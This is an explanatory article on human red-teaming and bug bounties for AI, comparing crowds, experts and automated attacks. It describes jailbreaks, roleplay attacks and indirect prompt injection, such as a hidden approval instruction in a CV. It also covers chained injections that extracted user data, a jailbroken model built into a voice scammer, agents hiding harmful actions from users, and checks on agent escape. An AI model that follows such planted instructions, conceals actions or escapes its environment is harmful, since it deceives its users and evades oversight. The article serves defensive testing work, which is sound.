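# Human red-teaming and bug bounties for AI systems

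## What red-teaming and bug bounties for AI are

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both to learn how people could misuse or hijack a model before anyone actually does.

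*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security later adopted the term, and Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. Several formats now in use were first tried a few years later, on systems far weaker than today's. In July 2021, Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks that paid members of the public had made on chatbots, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*.

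The term "red-teaming" is still used loosely. A firm that says it "red-teamed" a model may have spent an afternoon replaying an old list of prompts, or it may have given biologists access for weeks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveys the practice and concludes that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". It therefore helps to know the target of any exercise, meaning the model or product under attack, including its safeguards. A product usually contains more than the model. It may include a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones.

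### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. Suppose a school's homework assistant has a rule against giving finished answers. A pupil asks for the answer to question four, and the assistant refuses. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the assistant writes it, answers included. Ganguli and colleagues found a more harmful version of this, which they called a roleplay attack. They asked a model to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive text in that character's voice. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single question.

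In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model with tools, able to open email or run code) reads while working, and never interacts with the model directly. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve the application, and the model follows it. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and may never find out.

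In SQL injection, an attack on websites, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating that text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

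This openness is also why nobody can write a complete list of tests. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different messages of twenty fragments. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to test, and real conversations run much longer. Blocking known bad phrases does little, since an attacker can always reword them. New kinds of input also add new routes for attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-reading model that usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when Microsoft's testers laid the same words over a picture.

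Ganguli and colleagues also called the list of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", and their own data support this. Their models had trained partly on Python code, yet none of the attacks they collected asked for malicious programs. The roleplay attack was missing too; the researchers found it while trying out the models informally. A finite set of tests can prove that a flaw exists, but passing them all is at most evidence of low risk on the kinds of input tested, as Perez and colleagues put it.

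### Three kinds of automated test

The simplest automated test is a static test, a fixed set of known attacks replayed against a system. Its usual result is an attack success rate: successful attacks divided by attempts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to one of them, y is the forbidden behaviour, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A judge can be a program, a model or a person. HarmBench fixes a list of 510 forbidden behaviours so that researchers can compare attacks and defences on equal terms. The comparison is more delicate than it looks. Under the scoring methods of earlier papers, merely changing how much text the target could write moved the success rate by up to 30%.

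Static tests are cheap and repeatable, but they become less useful over time because developers fix the problems they cover and attackers try other methods. They can also be misleading. Earlier static tests had suggested that showing a model examples of good behaviour made it safer, but Ganguli and colleagues found that the model with the examples was no harder for live human attackers to break than the one without. They suspected that the fixed prompts had been less hostile than people are. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defence behaves, is a much harder test.

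In search, or optimisation, a program revises the attack piece by piece and keeps the changes that move the target closer to the forbidden reply. Some versions compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would make that reply more likely. This normally requires full access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems do not provide, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. They also found that basic handmade techniques often work just as well. Other search methods try many random variations on a request and need only the target's replies.

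The third kind uses an attacker model, a language model prompted or trained to write attacks on another model. Perez and colleagues built a basic version in which the attacker wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%, without anyone writing a test by hand. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker whenever the classifier rated an answer as offensive. In the most aggressive setting, the rate rose above 40%, but the attacker kept repeating one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Penalizing the attacker for drifting from its original way of writing restored some variety but led to fewer offensive answers.

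The classifier also limited the method, since any harm it failed to recognise went uncounted. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing. Developers can now use specially trained attackers, but the questions to ask are still how varied the attacks are and how reliably the results are judged.

### Four ways of using people

People can attack a system as staff, as contractors, as contestants or as bounty hunters. The arrangements differ most in what the money rewards.

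| Format | Who takes part | Usual access | What they are paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer's employees | Anything from an unfinished model to the live product | Their job |
| Contracted testers | Outside specialists, testing firms or crowdworkers | A version the developer chooses, often before release | Hours or tasks, whatever they find |
| Open competition | Anyone who signs up | A test environment built for the event | Prizes for results |
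| Bug bounty | The public, or applicants the developer accepts | Usually the released product | A valid report, generally the first of its flaw |

Microsoft's in-house red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. It only looks for problems, and the product teams fix them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends in-house testers for early testing that shows where outside testers should focus later, and for cases where trade secrets or the law prevent outside testing.

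A developer that contracts testers has to decide which version of the model to give them. An early model without safeguards lets experts see the worst it can do, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the results may be obsolete by launch. The released product lets them test every safeguard, including account enforcement, but by then the public has it too. How testers are paid also affects the results. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Some of them reused a template and changed one word at a time, which helped them finish more tasks but is a poor way to find flaws. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

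An open competition attracts many persistent attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people attacked 13 models whose names the organisers had disguised. Contestants could see the conversation they were trying to hijack and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would seldom have. They held 271,588 chats with the models, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all chats or 12.8% of judged submissions, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts it counts.

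In a bug bounty, outsiders choose when and how to test. The rules normally include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated limits. Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by validity, novelty and severity. Some AI bounties are open to all, while others admit only applicants with a suitable background, as OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) did. A bounty can also closely resemble a competition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person who got five biology questions answered with a single universal jailbreak.

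### How an AI bounty differs from a software bounty

A typical software bug bounty pays for reports of flaws such as a web address that displays another customer's invoices. The company's engineers open the address to confirm the flaw, fix the code and pay the finder. Twitter borrowed this process for its 2021 contest, but much of the process was unsuitable for the contest.

The target was the algorithm that chose how to crop pictures in the Twitter feed. For a week, anyone with an account on the bounty platform HackerOne could examine the model and its code and report harms. Tech Brew (2021) put the prize money at $7,000. The winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces; another found that it preferred English to Arabic script in memes. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Kyra Yee and Irene Font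 Peradejordi say the hardest part was writing a grading rubric precise enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of. They also concluded that the model had often learned its biases from its training data, recordings of where human eyes rest on a picture, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that the company had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm and not the one that ranks the timeline.

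Repairing language models poses the same problem. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty because, it says, safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs complaints about harmful content to a feedback button in the product, because the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. A developer can block the exact wording in a report within hours without fixing the underlying weakness.

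AI systems also behave probabilistically, so the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Ganguli and colleagues allowed for this by showing their attackers two replies at every turn, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a bad one. An attack that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. A bounty therefore has to set a minimum success rate. When OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems, it required a prompt injection to work at least half the time. An injection that worked 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who got it in front of a million agents could expect 100,000 successes.

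Whether a successful attack does any harm depends on what the model wrote. The same OpenAI programme rejects jailbreaks that yield only rude language or facts that anyone can find with a search engine. Mazeika and colleagues applied a similar standard when they chose behaviours for HarmBench, asking what a model would add to an ordinary web search. People disagree about these judgements even when they read the same transcript. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of their attacks again, agreement on how far each had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Using a yes-or-no verdict raised it only to 0.49. Some of the attacks asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether the rater knew enough chemistry to judge if the answer was dangerous or nonsense.

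## Deciding what needs human testers: what people find that automated tests miss

People are slow and expensive attackers, so a developer cannot have them test everything. They are best used to find flaws that a program would miss. Two published comparisons conflict less than they appear to about how many such flaws there are, mainly because they counted different things. In one, a crowd of contestants broke every scenario that both they and an automated search attempted, while the search failed on almost a third of them. In the other, people who automated their attacks solved far more challenges than people who typed them.

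### A crowd against a search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These defences add reminders to the model's instructions, retrain the model on known attacks, put a filter around it, or plant a hidden signal that should reveal tampering. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after replaying old attacks or running a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to the defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of static attacks, but it rose to 96% against an adaptive search.

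The search ran in a loop, with a language model writing eight new versions of an attack at a time. The program planted each version in the material the target would read and recorded what the target did. A second language model rated each result from 1 to 10. The program then showed the first model a selection of past attempts with their scores and prompted it to write better ones. The search could use up to 800 queries to find an attack that worked.

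To test human attackers, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The human and automated attacks both took place in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work. In a typical scenario, a user asks the agent about a calendar event, and text planted in the event is meant to make the agent email a stranger. Contestants weren't told whether a defence was in place. They wrote the planted text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

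The search and the contest overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues caution that this comparison has limits. Hundreds of people might attack a given scenario, while the automated search ran on it only once, with no restarts. The search's results varied considerably between runs, so the researchers expect that several independent runs would have done significantly better. The contestants also ranged from experts to beginners and spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. Matching the number of queries would not make the comparison fair, since a person may think for minutes before each query and a program can send hundreds in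 that time.

The result is therefore good evidence that a defence can survive one run of an automated search and still fail against a determined crowd, but much weaker evidence that a person is a better attacker than a program. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the programs have improved since. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's trained attacker model outperformed people on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, though they note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model did not cover.

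### People who use programs

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In its language-model challenges, a user typically wins by getting a model to give up a secret string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 of these challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. These percentages count all of a user's attempts on a challenge as a single unit. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

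Of the 347 cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, 187 mixed automated sessions with manual ones. In the other 160, a person had presumably still chosen the approach and set up the script. Crucible therefore compares people who use programs with people who do not, while Nasr and colleagues compared people with a program that ran on its own.

Users also chose for themselves whether to attack manually or with automation. Someone who writes a script to attack a chatbot is probably more skilled, or at least more committed, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The median user made 18 attempts across the whole site, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. The classification rules reinforced this difference, because the researchers began by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated. Automated sessions averaged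 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so part of automation's lead comes from persistence.

Another selection effect works in the opposite direction and could hide some of automation's advantage in the overall success rates. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people will write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation tends to appear on the harder ones. This also makes the solving times hard to interpret. Successful manual work was about 5.2 times faster at the median, but many of those quick solves were on problems that nobody would have bothered to automate.

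Whether human or automated testing works better also depends on the task. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a forbidden table. An automated session tried small variations in wording and database commands, and succeeded on the 614th attempt. Few people would have kept going that long. In another challenge, a user obtained a secret string on the twelfth try by turning the request into a guessing game. A program that only varied the wording of earlier requests could have missed this approach.

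These examples make sense, but the paper's broader claims about task types are weakly supported. It credits automation with an advantage in systematic exploration, but reports that manual solvers were 6.7 times faster on one challenge of that type. Several challenges also had only one or two automated solutions, too few to compare times reliably.

Much of the remaining conflict disappears if Crucible's results are counted the same way as the contest's. Nasr and colleagues gave people credit for a scenario if any contestant broke it. By that standard, the per-challenge results in Mulla and colleagues' paper show that people working by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges and people using automation solved 29. Only about four manual users tried one of the two challenges that none of them solved, and about 17 tried the other. About two automated users tried the one that automation didn't solve.

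So a typical individual did better with a program, but a crowd solved nearly everything with or without one. For a public product, the crowd is usually the better model of the threat, because an attacker who cannot find a jailbreak may be able to copy one from someone who did.

### An older comparison with unequal rules

The case for human testers used to look even stronger. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks with experienced testers at Scale AI, which does commercial red-teaming. Both tried to get four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to produce 240 of the forbidden behaviours in HarmBench.

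Up to three testers worked on each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the apparent successes. For the automated figure in the table, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activations | 51.7% | 8.3% |
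| LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET, a closed system | 70.4% | 0%, from its developers' own tests |

The human testers and the automated attacks worked under very different conditions. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and 91.6% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. Some of the automated attacks could access the model's internals, but the testers could not. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more. Li and colleagues warn against reading the study as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are superior. The CYGNET figures are even less comparable because the automated result came from a different test.

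The study mainly shows what automated testing left out in 2024. Programs that attack over several turns have since become common, so the size of the gap is little help to a developer deciding what needs human testers now. A more lasting finding is that the testers broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better. If that pattern is real, a developer who ranks defences by their automated scores may choose the one that people find easier to break.

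The researchers also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it. After a total of 240 hours, the testers had recovered answers to 51.2% of the 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers with specialist knowledge would do even better. Jailbreaking skill alone may not be enough when the attacker has to understand the answer.

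### How a low success rate can still mean failure

A success rate per attempt and a success rate per scenario can give opposite impressions of the same defence, as they do for MELON, one of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It flags any action the agent takes both times, because that action probably came from instructions planted in the material the agent read.

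In one scenario with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. On average, an attacker would need nine tries against the undefended agent and 250 against the defended one. That is a real improvement, particularly if the developer can detect repeated failures and block the account responsible. But it is not safety from a crowd. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

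P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.004 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 86.5%. With 50 attempts, the chance is only about 18%, so a developer who stopped there would probably have seen no successes. Reaching 95% would take roughly 750 attempts.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because the 0.4% figure is an average over people with very different abilities. Suppose that one contestant in 25 knows a technique that works on a tenth of attempts, and that everyone else always fails. The average is still 0.4%. If 500 contestants chosen at random make one attempt each, the chance of at least one success is still about 86.5%. If 50 contestants make ten attempts each, it falls to about 73%. If a single contestant makes all 500, it is about 4%, which is the chance of having chosen someone who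 knows the technique. The number of attempts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people made them and how skilled they were.

Learning may make a tester's later attempts more likely to succeed, because a person who has watched an agent refuse 100 times knows more about it than a beginner does. People also reuse what worked. After a contestant finds a weakness, their next ten successful submissions may be minor variations on one idea.

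These effects are hard to separate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the steady rate could mean that contestants kept finding new flaws or that they kept exploiting the same few.

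Human success rates can make a defence look harmful. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on one task, and 23.8% succeeded after the researchers added a filter called PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks inputs is unlikely to help an attacker, so the two challenges probably attracted different people or different amounts of practice. The same results include success rates of 0.0% for a few defended models, which seems inconsistent with contestants breaking all 29 scenarios. The scoring may explain this, since an attack also had to let the agent finish the user's task, but the paper does not reconcile the figures.

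### What people find in whole products

In all these comparisons, the attackers already had a goal and a place to attack. With a real product, somebody first has to decide what could go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the work of Microsoft's red team on more than 100 products. The team starts with the harm a system could cause where people will use it, then works out how an attacker might cause that harm. The same model poses different risks as a creative-writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patients' records, so testing the model alone cannot show whether either product is safe.

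Sometimes the team has to define a harm before anyone can test for it. When newer models seemed more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team asked whether a criminal could use one to run scams. They jailbroke a model, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to create an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The demonstration did not measure how many people would fall for it. Testers working from a list of forbidden questions probably would not have built it, because the danger came from combining the model with other readily available tools.

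Other flaws had little to do with the model. In an AI application that processed video, the team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media program. An attacker could potentially have reached the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. Testers would not have found this flaw by talking to the model, which shows why they need permission to examine the whole product, including the parts unrelated to AI. The example doesn't prove that only people can find such flaws, since a conventional security scanner might have found this one.

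Human testers can also see how small weaknesses combine into a serious one. In another operation, Microsoft's testers used prompt injections in less widely used languages to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A test that scored each step separately might have rated the first as a minor leak.

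Context matters even when the user isn't attacking the system. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. A reply can break no explicit rule and still be the wrong thing to say to that person. The testers were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. They argue that people have to make these judgements partly by noticing their own discomfort, which is hard to turn into an automated score.

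The evidence on language and culture is mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. They left open whether this would hold for languages with less training data. They also argue that translating an English test is not enough, because what counts as harmful can depend on local politics and customs. Automated attackers can also miss problems specific to a language or culture. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that can pursue new goals stated in ordinary language, but its developers neither trained nor evaluated it specifically for attacks in languages other than English.

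Microsoft's account is limited as evidence because the company chose which cases to publish and did not run an automated attacker on the same products to see what it would miss. The cases therefore don't show that automated tests could not have found the same problems. They do fit a complaint in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which calls many automated attacks "strong but narrow" because they search for one class of jailbreak and do not cover a range of harms. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar in their search program's successful attacks. The program had tried many encodings, formats and disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategy.

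### Dividing the work

A reasonable rule is to use automated attacks first whenever someone can specify the goal, the point of attack and a reliable check for success. Human testers should then attack whatever the automated attacks fail to break. They should also choose the goals and judge any result that a program cannot score reliably.

The evidence for starting with automated tests is strong. Nasr and colleagues tried their automated search on a larger set of AgentDojo cases, including some with Spotlighting, a defence that marks trusted text with special delimiters. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of cases, with a median of 14 queries, so hiring a crowd to break that system would waste money. Machines are also better at repeating a test, which a developer needs to do to estimate how often a failure occurs. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator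 for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times, though people still labelled the pictures by hand.

Human attackers become more useful when the automated search starts to fail. With the same defence on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% of cases. The easiest next step would be to restart it several times, since most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries and different runs could give different results. If the defence still holds, the best reason to bring in people is that, on the 29 shared scenarios, contestants broke the nine that a single run of the search did not. One tester would be too few, because even the best contestant failed on about a quarter of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling human attackers how the defence works, which their own contestants were not told.

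There is no comparable experiment on choosing goals, only examples of people noticing what existing tests had left out. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks for the security of AI agents and found that none required an attack to stay hidden from the user. They added that requirement to their contest. Concealment matters because a user has no chance to respond if an agent deletes a file and reports that all is well. An automated attacker could pursue concealment once someone had specified it as a goal, but none of the eight benchmarks would have rewarded it for doing so.

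The case for human judges is better documented. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker model could raise its score against one defence by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence's strength. AgentDojo's automatic checks also made mistakes during the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models judge simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. The developers of the 2026 general-purpose attacker relied on automated judges but acknowledged that human evaluation would have been better, with specialists needed for some of the harms.

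Once people have found a new kind of attack, a program can test variations on it. Microsoft's team does this with PyRIT, its open-source testing software, and Mulla and colleagues recommend the same combination. In their own data, though, Crucible users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who relied on automation alone. Users may have turned to programs only after failing by hand on the hardest problems, which would make the mixed approach look worse than it is. A fair comparison would require assigning similar people to each method on the same challenges, with equal time and budgets.

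## Recruiting people and running an exercise

Once a developer knows which questions need human testers, it has to decide whom to recruit, what to let them see and how to record what they do. Ahmad and colleagues report that, up to late 2024, OpenAI started with the open questions about a model and chose testers to suit them. It then decided which version the testers would attack, and prepared instructions, an interface and a reporting format. An organiser also has to set the testers' hours and look after their wellbeing, since they may spend that time writing hateful or violent requests.

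### Writing the threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Ahmad and colleagues reduce it to a question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For an assistant that reads customers' email, one answer might be that a stranger could send a message that makes it forward a customer's invoices. With that answer, rather than a general request to find out whether the assistant is "safe", the organisers can decide that the testers should be good at prompt injection, that they should control one incoming email and nothing else, and that an attack succeeds if an invoice leaves the account.

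At OpenAI, staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and have expectations about where the model has improved. Outside testers can then widen or narrow the list. This is efficient, but it reduces the testers' independence, which Ahmad and colleagues give as a reason for using outsiders. One remedy is to reserve part of the testers' time for whatever they think is worth trying. People testing speech in GPT-4o found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This was unintended, so a threat model that covered only malicious users could have missed it.

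Organisations can also overlook particular kinds of user. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after release, partly because organisations resisted change or carried on out of habit. Seventeen interviews can't show how common the problem is, and more than half of the interviewees had been doing the work for less than a year. Still, it takes little effort to find out who will use a product, and what could go wrong for them, before testing starts.

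### Choosing testers

The evidence on different kinds of testers comes from separate exercises, so it shows what each group can find more reliably than which group finds the most.

Domain experts are most useful when a model's answers are hard to judge. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect such expertise to matter more as models improve, since a judge has to understand an answer to recognise that it is dangerous. However, domain experts may have no experience of jailbreaking models.

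Organisers can put people with different expertise on the same team. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) describes a two-hour event at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The organisers invited 42 people with expertise in generative AI, offensive security, benchmarking or medical informatics. Each of the four teams had about ten people from a mix of specialities and career stages, which the organisers hoped would produce a wider range of attacks. One task was to make a model reproduce passages from copyrighted novels. Mixing specialities is sensible, but the event couldn't show whether it helped because all four teams were mixed.

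Security professionals are the natural choice when an attack has to get past several defences or reach other software, as with the outdated media program that Microsoft's team found. For simple jailbreaks, they may be more skilled than the job requires. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security-training platform. About 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, so a task like the last would be better for screening applicants. Sign-up figures are also a poor guide to turnout, since only 217 of the 504 people who registered took part.

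Some excellent jailbreakers have no technical background. The top performer on the original Arena, a public contest platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Few recruiters would have chosen a lawyer from a CV, which is a good argument for events that anyone can enter.

The best-known early event of this kind took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. It was the only one of Feffer and Sinha's six case studies in which the organiser was not testing its own model. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who found that attacks drawing on personal experience gave more interesting results. DEF CON has hosted further challenges since, and Dziemian and colleagues credit these and two other competitions with producing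 millions of interactions between attackers and models, though that total doesn't show how many different flaws people found.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes later public exercises that recruited in different ways. In late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a pilot exercise to any adult living in the United States. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three models break their rules. The organisers set loose entry requirements because they wanted a range of backgrounds and more public involvement in AI governance. A challenge in Singapore looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, which requires people who know those languages and cultures well.

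Members of an affected community can recognise harms that other people might miss. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often treat as inferior. In 45-minute sessions, the participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express that prejudice. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor and then gossips about him to a friend. Participants also objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the person to overcome it alone, which an outsider might easily have thought kind.

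The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. This 63% success rate is hard to compare with anything else because the participants scored the attacks themselves and no outsiders attempted the same task. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This is evidence that the two groups judge harm differently, not that insiders write better attacks, so an organiser should decide in advance whose rating counts.

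### Settling access

An organiser has to choose which version of the model to test, which safeguards to leave on, and how much of the system's workings testers can see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions.

| Version | What testing it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Emerging abilities, in time to guide the first safety training | Hard to use and less helpful, so it may understate what the model can do |
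| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | Users will get different protections |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | Whether some of the outer safeguards hold too | May lack the monitoring and account bans of the real product |
| Released product | How all the protections work together | The public already has it |

The first row is a reason not to rely on an early model to show the worst case. If the aim is to measure dangerous abilities, a fully trained model with its safeguards switched off is a better target. The same testers can then attack it with the safeguards on. If they get dangerous help only in the first round, the safeguards are probably working. Testers who see only the protected version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it.

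Testing a model without its safeguards requires more trust in the testers. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with safeguards, while its private contests sometimes use models without them and admit only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. Ahmad and colleagues add that a newly discovered jailbreak can leak to people who will misuse it, and that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

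An agent may also do damage while someone is testing it. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for its agents, monitors what the agents do, and has both staff and outsiders check whether an agent could escape. Contestants have to stay in control of the agents they test, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

The interface affects what testers try. OpenAI has given testers API access, the ordinary product, or a special platform that shows several replies to the same prompt side by side. API access suits people who automate their attacks, and testing in the ordinary product is closest to real use. The special platform makes replies easier to compare and lets organisers add set questions about each one, but a rigid form can steer people into narrow tasks when the organiser wanted them to explore.

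How much testers should see depends on what the organiser wants to learn. To find as many flaws as possible in the time available, testers should see everything that might help, including the agent's reasoning, its logs and a description of its defences. To estimate how hard the system would be for a real attacker to break, they should see only what that attacker could. An organiser who wants to do both can start with the restricted view and show testers the rest later, but can't do it in the reverse order because testers can't forget what they have seen.

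### Briefing, hours and records

OpenAI's instructions to testers may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the priority risks, and how to use the interface and report results. In exploratory work, testers often get broad instructions and can try what they like, while in more structured work the organiser sets the subjects, threat models and report format. Structured results are easier to compare, but exploratory testing is more likely to find problems that nobody listed in advance.

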